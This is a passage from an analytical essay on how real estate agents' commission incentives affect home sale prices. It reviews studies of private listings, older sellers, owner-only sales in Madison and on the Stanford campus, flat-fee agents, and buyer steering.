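Hayunga used about 700,000 sales, roughly 1 percent of them private. He compared houses in the same square kilometer with the same number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and controlled for around 50 features. Luxury houses sold privately brought a premium of about 8 percent. Hayunga argues that a patient agent can quietly look for the one buyer who values a house's particular features.

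That may happen, but his method also favors private sales. An owner who tries a private sale and gets no good offer can still list the house on the MLS, where it counts as an ordinary listing, so the private group contains mostly the attempts that worked. Leaving out the failed attempts could matter a great deal, because Bright MLS reported that nearly 90 percent of the houses its members first marketed privately ended up on the MLS. Some private sales also never appear in the MLS, even after the sale. And an owner who wasn't planning to move may sell privately only because someone made an unusually high offer.

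Zillow, by contrast, counts a quick sale as private only if the same agent or office handled both sides, which selects the deals with the strongest conflict of interest. Part of the 1.3 percent loss may come from that conflict rather than from the lack of publicity. The definition also makes Zillow's two loss totals partly overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Some of the loss could also come from sellers who were in a hurry or whose houses were in poor condition.

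The premium in Dallas shrank after May 2020, when the NAR began requiring agents to enter a house in the MLS within one business day of marketing it publicly. Hayunga thinks this left agents too little time to find the ideal buyer. In *The private listings premium that wasn't*, Zillow argues that the premium has vanished, but a statistically insignificant estimate of 0.9 percent doesn't show that it is zero. The NAR revised the rule again in March 2025.

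Almost everyone else in this dispute has a stake in it too. Private listings keep houses off Zillow's website, Compass promotes private listings to its clients, and listing services need agents to list with them. The 15 percent gap Bright MLS found is a poor measure of lost money, since it almost certainly reflects different kinds of houses. Listing an ordinary house privately seems more likely to bring a small loss than a gain, because a larger pool of buyers should usually produce a better offer. But neither Zillow nor Hayunga shows what the same house would have sold for if it had been listed the other way.

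### Older sellers

Some older sellers may be less able than other clients to question an agent's advice. *Aging and Housing Returns* matches property deeds from 1998 to 2022 with voter registration records to find each seller's age. The annual return on a home is about the same for sellers between 40 and 70, then declines. An 80-year-old earns about half a percentage point less per year than a 45-year-old. Over the average holding period of 11 years, this lowers the sale price by more than 5 percent, or over $20,000 on a $400,000 house.

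Poor upkeep and a lack of renovation explain about a quarter of the gap. Private sales and sales to investors explain another part, according to the working paper. An agent who regularly works with an investor may hope for more deals, or for both halves of the commission. Among sellers over 75, the annual gap was 0.55 percentage points for houses sold through the MLS, 0.87 for private sales, and about 1 for private sales to investors.

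The agents' choice of buyer and sales method doesn't fully explain why older people earned less when they sold. Those who sold through the MLS to buyers who weren't investors still earned 0.51 points less per year. Agents could have contributed to that difference by giving older clients worse advice about offers.

The best evidence that agents are partly responsible is Illinois's 2016 reform of private listings, after which the gap for older sellers fell from 0.83 to 0.40 points a year. The drop is surprisingly large, nearly as big as the difference between selling privately to an investor and selling through the MLS to an ordinary buyer. The reform presumably moved only some older sellers from one to the other, so something else may have changed in Illinois, or the estimate may be too high.

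Hacamo (2026), in *Discussion of “Aging and Housing Returns”*, raises further doubts. The main comparison doesn't control for a house's size or type, and the causal evidence comes from one reform in one state. The working paper finds no sign that older sellers were in more of a hurry, but it measures this from listings, and Hacamo points out that homes sold directly to investors have no listing. An older person who needs money for care, or who can't face strangers walking through the house, might choose a quick private sale even with an honest agent.

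## Owners who sell without an agent

Owners who sell without an agent ("for sale by owner", or FSBO) avoid the agent's conflict of interest, so they should escape any loss that agents' weak incentive causes clients. But they also give up the agent's knowledge and usually the multiple listing service (MLS). Comparing their prices with those of agents' clients therefore shows whether using an agent raises the sale price on balance.

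The two best studies find no sign that agents get higher prices than owners who sell on their own. In Madison, Wisconsin, owners who sold through a cheap website got at least as much as agents' clients, even before counting the commission they saved. On the Stanford University campus, agents' clients seem to have got less than owners who sold alone, although the first version of that study found no difference. It is harder to say how much of this comes from agents' incentives, because people who sell alone tend to be unusual.

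### Why the industry's figures show little

The NAR has long cited the higher median price of homes sold through agents. In its 2005 survey, the median price was $230,000 for sellers who used an agent and $198,200 for those who didn't, a difference of 16 percent. The NAR's website added that the two groups sold similar types of homes. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007) quote this claim in their study of Madison, *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*.

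The gap was about the same twenty years later. In the National Association of Realtors' *2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* (2025), the median price was $425,000 for homes sold with an agent and $360,000 for homes sold by their owners, a difference of 18 percent. Only 5 percent of sales were by owners, a record low, down from 21 percent in 1985, and 91 percent of sellers used an agent.

These medians describe different houses. Suppose a town has only two kinds of house, worth $360,000 and $425,000, and each sells for the same price with or without an agent. If 60 percent of agents' sales are of the more expensive kind and 60 percent of owners' sales are of the cheaper kind, the median is $425,000 for agents' sales and $360,000 for owners' sales. That is the gap in the NAR's survey, even though agents in this town add nothing to the price.

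The trade associations now partly concede this. Florida Realtors notes that owners who sell alone more often have mobile homes or rural property. Virginia Realtors' *Key Takeaways from NAR’s 2025 Profile of Home Buyers and Sellers* (2025) reports that 30 percent of these owners sold alone mainly because the buyer was a friend, relative or neighbor. Some of them, such as a parent selling to a daughter, may not have wanted the highest price.

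Early attempts to adjust for differences between houses gave mixed results. *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?* (Bernheim and Meer, 2008) lists two studies from the 1980s that found higher prices with an agent and two others that found no difference. One early study used only 134 sales, in two condominium complexes, and another used only 118.

### A website that cost $150

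In 1998 Christie Miller and Mary Clare Murphy started FSBOMadison.com with ten listings, nine from newspaper advertisements and one for Murphy's own house. For most of the next six years, owners paid $150 for a six-month listing and a yard sign, while agents in Madison charged a 6 percent commission.

Hendel and colleagues combined the website's records with those of the local MLS and the city assessor to get 15,606 listings of single-family houses from 1998 to 2004, excluding new houses and those with major renovations. The assessor's records include the condition of the interior and exterior and the age of the roof and furnace, which most sales records lack.

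The website's share of new listings rose from 6 percent in its first year to about 20 percent by 2000 and 26 percent by 2004. The table shows what happened to all the listings over the period.

| First listed on | Sold there | Sold through the other | Did not sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSBOMadison.com | 68.6% | 22.2% | 9.2% |
| MLS | 86.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% |

In the raw data, houses sold on the website fetched 11 percent more than those sold on the MLS, the opposite of the national pattern. Most of that gap arose because the website's share of sales grew while house prices were rising. Controlling for the date of sale reduced the premium to 4.0 percent, and also controlling for the house and neighborhood reduced it to 3.2 percent. For all houses first listed on the website, wherever they eventually sold, the premium was 3.1 percent.

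These are prices before commission. An owner who sold a house for $300,000 on the website would keep $17,850 more than an agent's client who sold at the same price. The owner would save about half that if the buyer had an agent and the owner agreed to pay that agent's usual 3 percent.

Agents did sell houses faster. Houses first listed on the website took an average of 20 days longer to sell, mostly because those that moved to the MLS took 69 days longer. Houses that sold on the website took about as long as those on the MLS, but this comparison is biased toward the website because it includes only owners who found a buyer before giving up. Among houses that eventually sold, 53 percent sold within 90 days, and starting on the website lowered that chance by about 12 percentage points.

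At the $500 a week assumed in the earlier example, a 20-day delay costs an owner about $1,400, much less than the commission. The owner also has to answer calls, show the house and handle the paperwork. Hendel and colleagues therefore think agents provide speed and convenience, but that clients pay the full commission for these and get none of it back through a higher price.

The published version, Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2009), also finds that owners who sold without an agent got prices no lower than those who used one, but took longer to sell. The working paper interpreted the slower sales as a sign that the website had too few users. The published version is more cautious and reports no direct evidence that the website's size was the problem.

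### Better houses or better sellers

Owners got 3 percent more on a website that fewer buyers knew about, which is odd. Agents could have given their clients bad advice, but it could also be that the houses on the website were better or their owners were better at selling.

Differences in house quality seem unlikely to explain the premium. In the data, 2,023 houses sold more than once, and 645 of them sold through different channels. When Hendel and colleagues compared sales of the same house, the premium for starting on the website was 2.5 percent, almost the same as the 2.7 percent they got for this group with the usual controls. Lasting differences such as the layout or the view therefore don't account for it. Temporary differences such as fresh paint still could, as they may have for agents' own houses in Phoenix, although the assessor's condition ratings should capture some of them.

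A more serious possibility is that the website attracts better sellers. In Hendel and colleagues' model, a patient owner tries the cheap website first and moves to the MLS if the house doesn't sell, while an owner in a hurry goes straight to the MLS. Nobody has a reason to move from the MLS to the website, because buyers who use the website also look at the MLS and have already seen the house. In the table, only 30 of the 12,468 houses first listed on the MLS ended up selling on the website, which fits the model well.

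Sklarz and Miller (2017), writing for the data firm Collateral Analytics, similarly argue that sellers who want a fast sale are more likely to hire an agent. Owners who sell alone could therefore get equal or higher prices just because they are in less of a hurry.

Patient owners should get more even when they use an agent, and there is some evidence that they do. Among houses listed on the MLS from the start, sellers who had used the website for another sale got 0.9 percent more than other sellers, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Nevo thinks these sellers are probably better at bargaining, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Superfluousness of Realtors* (2015). Nevo also suggests that buyers may have expected bargains from owners and been less wary.

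Owners who started on the website and then moved to the MLS still sold for 2.9 percent more than owners who had started on the MLS. Owners who found a buyer on the website did only 0.3 points better than that, an insignificant difference. Nearly all of the owners who moved must have had an agent by then. If agents' advice had lowered other clients' prices by 3 percent, it should have lowered these owners' prices by a similar amount.

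The simpler explanation for this is that these owners were patient or good at bargaining, and remained so after hiring an agent. But it could also be consistent with agents giving bad advice. After several months of dealing directly with buyers, an owner has a better idea of what the house is worth, so an agent would find it harder to talk them into accepting a low offer, as Levitt and Syverson's theory predicts.

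### The same seller with and without an agent

Comparing sales by the same person is the most direct way to hold patience and skill fixed. Hendel and colleagues matched names to find 265 sellers who had listed houses on both the website and the MLS, with 744 sales among them. These sellers got 1.65 percent more when they started on the website, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the premium vanishes.

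That conclusion is too strong. The margin of error is about 3.6 points, so the true premium for the same seller could be anywhere from about −2 to 5.3 percent, which includes both zero and the original 3.1 percent. People who sell several houses within seven years are also unusual, and some may be landlords or investors. The estimate does rule out a large price advantage from using an agent, including one large enough to cover a 6 percent commission.

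Hendel and colleagues also used agents' own homes as a benchmark. Agents who sell their own homes on the MLS have professional skill and full access to buyers. Ordinary owners are presumably no better at bargaining than agents, so if the website lowered prices, owners who used it should get lower prices than agents selling their own homes.

In Madison, agents' own homes sold for 2.1 percent more than clients' homes. Owners who sold through a website without an agent got 1.1 percent more than agents did for their own homes, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two groups who made their own decisions therefore did about equally well, and both did better than clients, as one would expect if agents' advice costs clients 2 or 3 percent of the sale price.

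It is also what we would expect if both groups are more patient or more skilled than the average seller. Agents' own homes in Madison sold about as fast as clients' homes overall, and were 7 percentage points more likely to sell within 90 days, which doesn't support the idea that agents hold out longer for themselves. Most of the newer studies in other cities also found that agents' own homes took no longer to sell.

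A rough calculation suggests that both explanations could be partly true. If 0.9 points of the 3.1 percent premium come from being the kind of person who sells alone, about 2.2 points remain. This is close to the 2.1 percent premium on agents' own homes and not far from the 1.65 percent premium for the same seller. All three figures are consistent with agents costing their clients around 2 percent of the price. But each is imprecise, and the evidence from owners who moved to the MLS and kept their premium suggests a smaller cost.

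### The Stanford campus

In Madison, an owner who sells without an agent also gives up the multiple listing service (MLS). A poor result for agents could therefore mean that the MLS is valuable but the agents' advice is bad enough to offset its benefit. Bernheim and Meer avoided this problem by studying a market in which all sellers use the same listing service.

Stanford owns the land under roughly 800 houses and condominiums and allows only faculty and some senior staff to buy them. The university's housing office lists homes for free, and essentially all sellers use this service, with or without an agent. A seller who hires an agent at the usual 5 or 6 percent commission therefore pays for advice, promotion and negotiation, not for access to buyers.

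Agents handled few campus home sales in the 1980s but 59.5 percent in 2006. Bernheim and Meer have anecdotal evidence that the rise came from several agents marketing themselves aggressively, not from a change in what sellers wanted. The rise makes the campus useful for research because the same home often sold without an agent in the 1980s and with one later.

The study exists in several versions with different results. The original was Bernheim and Meer's 2008 working paper, *How Much Value Do Real Estate Brokers Add?* The 2012 revision has a new title and a new main result.

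| | Original, 2008 | Revision, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1980–2005 | 1980 to January 2008 |
| Sales (with an agent) | 680 (95) | 755 (133) |
| Price with an agent, adjusted only for the year | 32% higher | 43% higher |
| Also adjusted for the home's recorded features | No difference | No difference |
| Same home compared over time | No difference | 5.9% lower |
| Same home, with separate price trends for different kinds of home | Not estimated | 7.5–7.7% lower |
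| Time to sell, same home | 42% shorter | 6% shorter (not significant) |

The raw price gap is as large as in the NAR's surveys, but it comes entirely from agents selling bigger and better homes. After accounting for this difference, agents in the original version have no effect on the price but sell homes much faster. In the revised version, they lower the price and may not save any time.

Bernheim and Meer report that leaving out the sales since January 2007 changes the revised estimates only slightly, so most of the change from the earlier estimates must come from the 2006 sales or from corrections to older records. Some corrections seem likely, since the number of recorded campus sales fell from 1,122 to 1,064 even though the revision covers two more years.

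The two price estimates are also closer than they look. The original estimate of zero has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which just includes the 5.9 percent loss. The 5.9 percent figure is significant only at the 10 percent level. The 7.5 percent figure is significant at the 5 percent level, but the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. These comparisons depend on the 189 homes that sold more than once, so a few unusual sales could change the results a lot.

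Bernheim and Meer's 2010 draft, *Do Sellers' Brokers Raise or Reduce Home Prices?*, already estimated the loss at 5.9 to 7.7 percent. *Economic Inquiry* published the paper under the same title as the 2012 revision (Bernheim and Meer, 2013). The later result deserves more weight because it uses more sales and allows prices of different kinds of home to rise at different rates. But the finding is fragile because it changed so much between versions.

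In both versions, agents didn't raise sale prices enough to cover their commission. With a 5 percent commission, the price would have to rise by 5.3 percent for the seller to break even, and neither version finds any increase when it compares sales of the same home over time.

### How an agent could lower the price

Agents may have lowered sale prices by advising sellers to set lower asking prices. In the revised study, Bernheim and Meer compared the same home over time and found that initial asking prices were about 6 percent lower with an agent, almost the same as the gap in sale prices. This evidence is weak, because the gap in asking prices shrinks to about 4 percent and is no longer statistically significant when they control for how long the seller had lived in the home.

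A quick sale would be an obvious reason to hire an agent. Without the same-home comparison, the revised estimates imply that about half of homes with an agent sold within two months, compared with a quarter of those without. By the end of six months the shares were nearly equal, at 81 and 78 percent. Agents may have priced homes to sell quickly, or sellers who needed to move may have hired agents for that reason.

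Bernheim and Meer tried to check whether people who hired agents were weaker negotiators. They looked at 125 purchases by people who also appear in the data as sellers. Those who used an agent to sell got about as large a discount when they bought as other buyers did. But only 17 of the 125 had used an agent, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

The check is also better at detecting poor bargaining than at detecting a deadline. A professor who takes a job at another university may hire an agent and accept a low offer to leave by August. How hard the professor bargained when buying the house ten years earlier would not reveal that deadline. The home's condition could also have changed between sales. Bernheim and Meer argue that agents tend to sell better homes, so missing information about quality should make agents look better than they are. That is true of lasting qualities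 such as size, but a large house can still have a worn kitchen by the time its owner calls an agent.

The results also depend on a few agents, two of whom handled 59 of the 133 sales. One agent got noticeably higher prices than the rest, and two firms accounted for almost all of the faster sales. The results from the campus market may therefore reflect those few agents as much as the usual commission.

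Bernheim and Meer gave an early draft to the housing office in late 2006, and it circulated among homeowners. The share of sellers who used an agent fell from 59.5 percent in 2006 to 28.6 percent in 2007. The draft presumably reported something close to the original result, that agents don't raise the price, rather than the later one, that they lower it. If the draft caused the drop, many sellers must have been paying the commission because they believed an agent would get them a better price.

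### Listing, expertise and incentive

An agent changes the price in three ways. The MLS listing may raise it by some amount L, and the agent's expertise may raise it by E. The weak incentive may lower it by I, through too little effort or biased advice. The full effect of hiring an agent is then

price with an agent − price without one = L + E − I

Each comparison holds some of these constant, provided that the houses and sellers are otherwise alike.

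| Comparison | Listing | Expertise | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own homes and clients' homes, Chicago | Same | Same | Different | Agents' own homes 3.7% higher |
| Owners on the website and agents' clients, Madison | Different | Different | Different | Owners 3.1% higher |
| Owners on the website and agents' own homes, Madison | Different | Different | Same | Owners 1.1% higher (not significant) |
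| Agents' clients and owners selling alone, Stanford | Same | Different | Different | Clients 5.9–7.7% lower (no difference in the original version) |

Only the Chicago comparison in the table isolates I, so the dispute about better-kept houses matters a great deal. The Madison comparison measures the whole sum, and the Stanford comparison measures E − I.

The Madison result could therefore understate the problem with agents' advice. If the MLS helps a seller at all, L is positive, and a total of zero means that E − I is negative. Bernheim and Meer make this point but add that the Madison estimates are too imprecise to prove it. Owners who sold through the website did as well as agents selling their own homes on the MLS, which suggests that L and E together added little to prices in Madison.

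Taken at face value, the revised Stanford result implies that the weak incentive costs clients at least 6 to 8 percent, since agents' expertise presumably doesn't lower prices. That is about twice the premium on agents' own homes in Chicago, and several times the premium that remains in Phoenix after controlling for the listing text. It is hard to see why agents would treat Stanford professors so much worse than other clients, who probably know less about the market.

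The true loss at Stanford is therefore probably smaller than the estimate. A loss of 2 percent would be consistent with the revised Stanford data, the Madison data and the lower estimates of the agent-owned premium. Chance and sellers under pressure to sell could account for the rest of the estimated loss.

An agent's expertise may also be worth less on the campus than elsewhere. The housing office gives sellers the prices of past sales and helps with the paperwork, and every eligible buyer can see every listing, whereas an owner in an ordinary suburb has to find buyers among strangers. Bernheim and Meer reply that local newspapers published much the same price information in nearby towns, and that anyone can pay an appraiser. They also point out that finding and screening buyers is mostly the job of the buyer's agent, and an owner selling alone could still offer to pay that agent.

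All of the sales in both studies took place before the housing crash, and no equally careful comparison seems to have appeared in the past five years. One would be harder to do now because owners make only 5 percent of sales, many of them to people they already know, so few sell alone on the open market. Sellers who pay a flat fee for an MLS listing and do the rest themselves would make a better comparison group, since they reach the same buyers as full-service clients. Hendel and colleagues wanted to study these sellers, but by the end of 2004 there were too few of them in Madison.

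## Other ways of paying the agent

If agents sell clients' houses too cheaply because they keep only 1.5 percent of the price, paying them differently should change the prices. Agents who keep twice the usual share don't seem to do any better for their clients. Sellers who pay an agent a flat fee generally get at least as much as other sellers, but they also do more of the selling themselves, so the fee may not be the reason.

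### Agents who keep the whole listing commission

At RE/MAX, a US brokerage chain, agents pay the firm a fixed fee and keep the full listing commission, so they earn about 3 percent of the sale price instead of 1.5 percent. Munneke and Yavas (2001), in *Incentives and Performance in Real Estate Brokerage*, compared agents who keep the full commission with agents who split it. Both groups' houses sold for the same price and took equally long to sell, as their model had predicted.

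The effect of doubling an agent's share may be too small to detect. In the earlier example, where weekly offers range from $280,000 to $320,000, doubling the share to 3 percent raises the lowest offer the agent will accept from $287,300 to $296,900, and raises the average sale price by about $4,800, or 1.6 percent. Levitt and Syverson object that Munneke and Yavas had a small data set, so their tests could easily miss a real difference.

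Even Levitt and Syverson's best model for Chicago leaves price differences of about 12 percent between similar houses unexplained. With that much variation, a rough calculation suggests the test would need about 900 sales by each kind of agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.6 percent gap.

Levitt and Syverson also think that RE/MAX attracts the most productive agents. Such agents might get better prices anyway, but their time is worth more. Under the stopping rule, doubling both an agent's share and weekly cost leaves the agent just as impatient. Agents who earn more per sale also have more reason to look for new clients, which leaves less time for each house. The RE/MAX result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a single client offered an agent a larger share.

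### Flat fees in the Netherlands

Traditional Dutch agents charge about 2 percent of the price, due after the sale. In 2005, some agents began charging a flat fee of 400 to 1,300 euros up front instead. These flat-fee agents list the house, advise on the asking price and negotiate, but the owner shows buyers around.

An agent paid up front earns nothing by talking the client into accepting a low offer, unlike an agent paid per deal. A quick sale might save the agent some work, but not much when the owner handles the viewings.

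Gautier, Siegmann and van Vuuren (2017), in *Real-Estate Agent Commission Structure and Sales Performance*, studied 380,252 sales of 162,061 houses. Each house sold at least twice, so they could compare sales of the same house through different kinds of agent. Houses sold for 2.7 percent more (plus or minus about 1 point) with a flat-fee agent than with a traditional one, or about 5,300 euros on the average house. Asking prices were 2.6 percent higher, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. If traditional agents cost their clients money, most of the harm may come from their advice on the asking price, before any offer arrives.

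The houses also appeared to sell 18 percent faster with a flat-fee agent, but this is probably misleading. Houses with a flat-fee agent were about 6 percentage points less likely to sell at all, and the average leaves out slow houses whose owners gave up. When Gautier and colleagues counted the unsold houses, the two groups sold at almost the same speed. Correcting for the missing sales only changed the price gap from 3.0 to 2.9 percent.

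Flat fees might attract patient owners or good bargainers. In Madison, owners who started on the website and later moved to the MLS kept their price advantage, which suggests the advantage came from the owners. Dutch sellers who left a flat-fee agent for a traditional one got no significant premium.

The paper has probably reversed two rows of its Dutch figures for these sellers, because the margin of error is eight times as large for the 3,680 who left flat-fee agents as for the 80 who moved the other way. If so, those who left flat-fee agents got about 0.5 percent more than other clients of traditional agents, plus or minus 0.9 points, which is still well short of 2.7 percent. But owners who switch may have houses that are hard to sell, which could hide the benefit of patience.

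The gap shrank in the last three months of the year, from 3.1 to 1.5 percent. Gautier and colleagues think traditional agents work harder then to reach their annual sales targets. This suggests that part of the gap comes from too little effort during the rest of the year. Another part may come from the viewings, because an owner who meets every buyer learns how much interest there is and may be harder to persuade that the asking price is too high.

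### Flat fees in the United States

Sellers who pay a flat fee for an MLS listing were too rare in Madison to study, but *The Good, the Bad, and the Ordinary* (Cunningham, Gerardi and Shen, 2022) includes enough of them. It covers single-family sales in Minneapolis, Houston and Charlotte from 2000 to 2019, according to the University of Florida's *Do real estate agents provide value?*.

Levitt and Syverson also studied flat-fee agents, in a separate 2008 paper. Its main result, according to the podcast National Real Estate Forum (2017), was that these agents got the same price as full-commission agents but took longer to sell. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2015) note in *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle* that flat-fee agents had a market share of only 1 to 2.5 percent in the 2008 study. *Sale Price, Marketing Time, and Limited Service Listings* examined agents who offer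 only some of the usual services.

| Study | Agents compared with traditional ones | Price before commission | Time to sell | Chance of selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | Upfront flat fee | 2.7% higher | No clear difference, counting unsold houses | Lower |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Flat fee for an MLS listing | 1–4% higher | Longer | Lower |
| Levitt and Syverson | Flat fee | Same | Longer | Not reported here |
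| *Limited Service Listings* | Limited service | Higher | Shorter | Not reported here |

None of these studies finds that sellers get a lower price by using a cheaper agent. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ordinary* compares two groups of sellers who both use the MLS, so the gap between them measures the harm from a traditional agent's weak incentive minus the value of the agent's expertise. A net harm of 1 to 4 percent is consistent with the rough 2 percent estimate for Madison.

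However, one would also expect higher prices, longer waits and more failed sales from owners who insist on a high price. Such owners might choose a flat fee because they don't want an agent urging them to compromise. The prices also cover only completed sales, so they leave out owners who held out for too much and never sold.

Cunningham and colleagues also find large differences between agents in the prices they negotiate and how fast they sell. Most agents don't get better prices than sellers without a conventional agent, but some do. If a client can identify one of the better agents, the choice of agent may matter more than how the agent is paid.

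### A commission that rises above a threshold

A client could keep the agent's total pay about the same but make much more of it depend on the sale price. Suppose the agent in the earlier example gets $2,100 for any sale, plus 20 percent of everything above $300,000. The agent then earns $4,100 at a price of $310,000 and $6,100 at $320,000. Under the usual 1.5 percent, the same $10,000 increase in price adds $150 to the agent's pay.

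With a weekly cost of $200, this agent would hold out for about $311,100 and wait four and a half weeks on average. The average price rises from $303,700 to $315,500. The agent's average pay rises by about $650, just enough to cover the extra weeks of work. After commissions and the cost of waiting, the client gains about $9,000.

The gain depends on choosing the right threshold. If the client sets it at $312,000 instead of $300,000, an agent with an offer below the threshold can expect another week to add only $160 to their pay. The week costs them $200, so they take the first offer, which is $300,000 on average. Setting the threshold 4 percent too high leads to a lower average sale price than the old contract. If the threshold is too low, the agent still waits for better offers, but the client pays more than necessary. At $270,000, the agent would get an extra $6,000 on every sale.

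Usually only the agent knows the right threshold, and the agent wants it to be low, which Levitt and Syverson consider the main obstacle to such contracts. A client could ask several agents to compete for the listing by proposing thresholds, but most sellers contact only one. Levitt and Syverson suggest that an easy improvement would be to pay no percentage on the part of the price that nearly any agent could get. The only obvious reason to pay it is that a single rate is simpler.

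Brokerage firms already use rising commissions, but to reward an agent's total revenue rather than the price of each sale. Barwick and colleagues describe "accelerators", under which agents keep a larger share as their commission revenue grows. One large chain, Keller Williams, has a profit-sharing formula with seven steps. An agent can raise total revenue much more by closing another sale than by getting a better price on the current one. Barwick and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Larkin in which software salespeople changed the timing of their deals to exploit an accelerating commission. An agent close to the next step could likewise have an extra reason to hurry a client.

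### Buying the house, charging by the hour and hiring an appraiser

A dealer who buys the house and resells it has to pay interest while it stands empty. This costs 1.5 to 4.5 percent of the price over three to six months, by Levitt and Syverson's figures. That could easily exceed the harm from an agent's weak incentive, especially if the harm is closer to 2 percent than to 3.7. Using a dealer looks even worse from society's point of view, because leaving a house empty is a waste, whereas a low price only moves money from the seller to the buyer.

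An owner who sells to a dealer still faces someone who knows more about prices. An agent with a weak incentive gains slightly when the price rises, but a dealer gains a dollar for every dollar the owner gives up. Companies now offer to buy homes instantly online, and an owner who needs to move by next month may find this worth the cost, but one mainly worried about selling too cheaply probably would not.

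Paying by the hour can reverse the bias toward a quick sale. An agent who charges $60 an hour and works five hours a week on a house earns $300 for each extra week it takes to sell. If the agent has few other clients, that is a reason to recommend waiting. The client also has to trust the agent's count of the hours and pay even if the house never sells. The American Action Forum, a think tank, expected that a more competitive market might produce flat fees and even hourly rates. Flat fees have attracted more interest so far. WBHM's *Real estate agent commissions too high?* reports that the rule changes after the 2024 settlement created an opening for flat-fee brokerages.

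With an upfront fee, the client also risks paying for nothing, but the amounts are small in the Netherlands. If two in three houses sell, a fee of 1,300 euros works out to 1,950 euros per sale, compared with about 3,900 euros for a traditional agent who charges 2 percent of the average price. The larger drawback is that an agent who has already been paid has little reason to work hard.

A client could keep the usual agent and hire an appraiser to check the agent's advice. In the earlier example of biased advice about a single offer, even an honest and perfectly informed adviser would add only $900 to the value of the agent's advice. An appraiser would add less, because appraisers estimate what a house is worth, not whether a better buyer will appear next week. They are also paid whether or not they're right, so they may not take much care, as Levitt and Syverson point out. These limits may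 help explain why so few sellers hire one.

Appraisals could be more useful for setting the threshold in a rising commission. But an appraisal can easily be 4 percent too high, which is enough to remove the incentive in the example.

### Steering buyers away from low commissions

Sellers who want to pay less also face steering, in which buyer's agents favor houses whose sellers pay them more. Agents could do this because, until the 2024 settlement, the MLS showed agents, but not buyers, what each seller would pay the buyer's agent.

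The incentive to steer buyers is much stronger than the incentive to negotiate a good price. On a $400,000 house, a buyer's agent who keeps 60 percent of their side's commission, the median share in a 2007 survey that Barwick and colleagues cite, loses $1,200 if the seller offers 2 percent instead of 2.5. At 2.5 percent, a $10,000 change in the price changes the agent's pay by only $150.

Barwick and colleagues studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. About 59 percent of the listings offered the buyer's agent a 2.5 percent commission, and 31 percent offered 2 percent. Houses listed with a commission below 2.5 percent were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to do so, but their sale prices differed little from those of other houses.

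Listing agents might work less hard on houses that offer the buyer's agent a lower commission, so Barwick and colleagues compared houses that the same agent listed in the same year for listing commissions within $500 of each other. The houses that offered the buyer's agent less were still less likely to sell. This disadvantage remained when the researchers checked whether the sellers were just more patient, by comparing asking prices with predicted prices and by following the same sellers across several sales. It was larger in neighborhoods where more of the other listings offered a high commission, as one would expect if agents take buyers to those houses instead.

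The seller of a $400,000 house saves about $2,000 by offering a commission half a percentage point lower. Barwick and Wong (2019), in *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, report that low-commission houses stayed on the market about 20 days longer. At the weekly cost in the earlier examples, scaled to this price, that delay costs the seller about $1,900, almost as much as the lower commission saves, and the house is also less likely to sell.

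More recent data show a similar pattern. ConsumerAffairs' *Study finds real estate agents steer buyers away from low-commission homes* describes an analysis of 265,000 listings in 30 US markets in 2021 and 2022. Houses with the lowest commissions for buyer's agents took 33 percent longer to sell.

Steering explains why sellers don't cut the buyer's agent's pay. It doesn't directly explain why they pay their own agent a flat percentage, since a seller could change that contract and still offer the buyer's agent the usual rate. Retaliation by other brokers might explain it. Grochulski and Wang describe a 2025 model by Hatfield and colleagues in which brokers refuse to work with anyone who undercuts the standard rate. Few agents could withstand such a boycott. In Massachusetts, the busiest tenth of agents took part in 81 percent of sales, according to Barwick and Wong.

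### Why the rate stays near 6 percent

Grochulski and Wang ask why the commission rate settled at 6 percent and not, say, 9. They treat the brokers as a single platform that connects buyers and sellers. The platform attracts buyers with free help and signs them to exclusive contracts. Once nearly all buyers are on it, a seller who avoids the platform has little chance of finding a buyer.

The seller's realistic alternative is then to keep the house, move away and rent it out. Renting it out involves costs such as finding tenants, paying a manager and repairing damage. If these add up to 6 percent of the house's value, the owner of a $300,000 house would be willing to pay up to $18,000 to sell. The platform charges the full 6 percent because a lower rate would attract only a few more sellers and reduce what all the others pay.

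The model explains why expensive and cheap houses carry the same commission rate, if the cost of renting out a house is proportional to its value. It also explains why the internet hasn't lowered the rate, since it made buyers easier to find but did little to reduce the cost of being an absentee landlord. The model predicts higher commissions where rents are low relative to house prices, because renting the house out is then less attractive. Grochulski and Wang found this pattern across 77 local markets in 2019.

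That is reasonable support, although expensive cities differ in many other ways. The model also assumes that brokers don't compete on price, which would require something like steering or retaliation. Grochulski and Wang recommend banning exclusive contracts with buyers. The 2024 settlement instead required buyers to sign an agreement with their agent. If those agreements are exclusive, they could help the platform keep buyers.

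None of this fully explains why agents get the same percentage of every dollar. Commissions are much lower in some other countries, including the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden, where Barwick and Wong put the typical rate below 2 percent. Yet most countries use a fixed percentage, according to Gautier and colleagues. Simplicity is probably a large part of the reason. Both sides can understand a percentage, and they don't have to agree on what the house is worth before signing.

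Lower commissions wouldn't solve the problem of bad advice. According to Grochulski and Wang, Kim finds that commissions would fall by 50 percent if buyers and sellers each had to pay their own broker. If the listing commission in the earlier example fell from 3 to 1.5 percent, the agent would get 0.75 percent and would accept any offer. The client would save about $4,700 in commission but sell for $3,700 less, for a net gain of only about $1,000.

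### Reputation and referrals

An agent who does well for a client may get more business from the client's friends. These referrals could easily matter more to the agent than the extra commission from a higher price. Suppose that holding out for another $10,000 raises the chance of one referral by 5 percentage points, and a referral is worth $4,500. The higher chance of a referral adds $225 to the agent's expected income, while the extra commission adds $150.

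Referrals depend on what clients notice, and clients can see only whether their house sold and how long it took. A quick sale at a slightly low price may leave a client very happy with the agent, so referrals could reward the same haste as the commission does.

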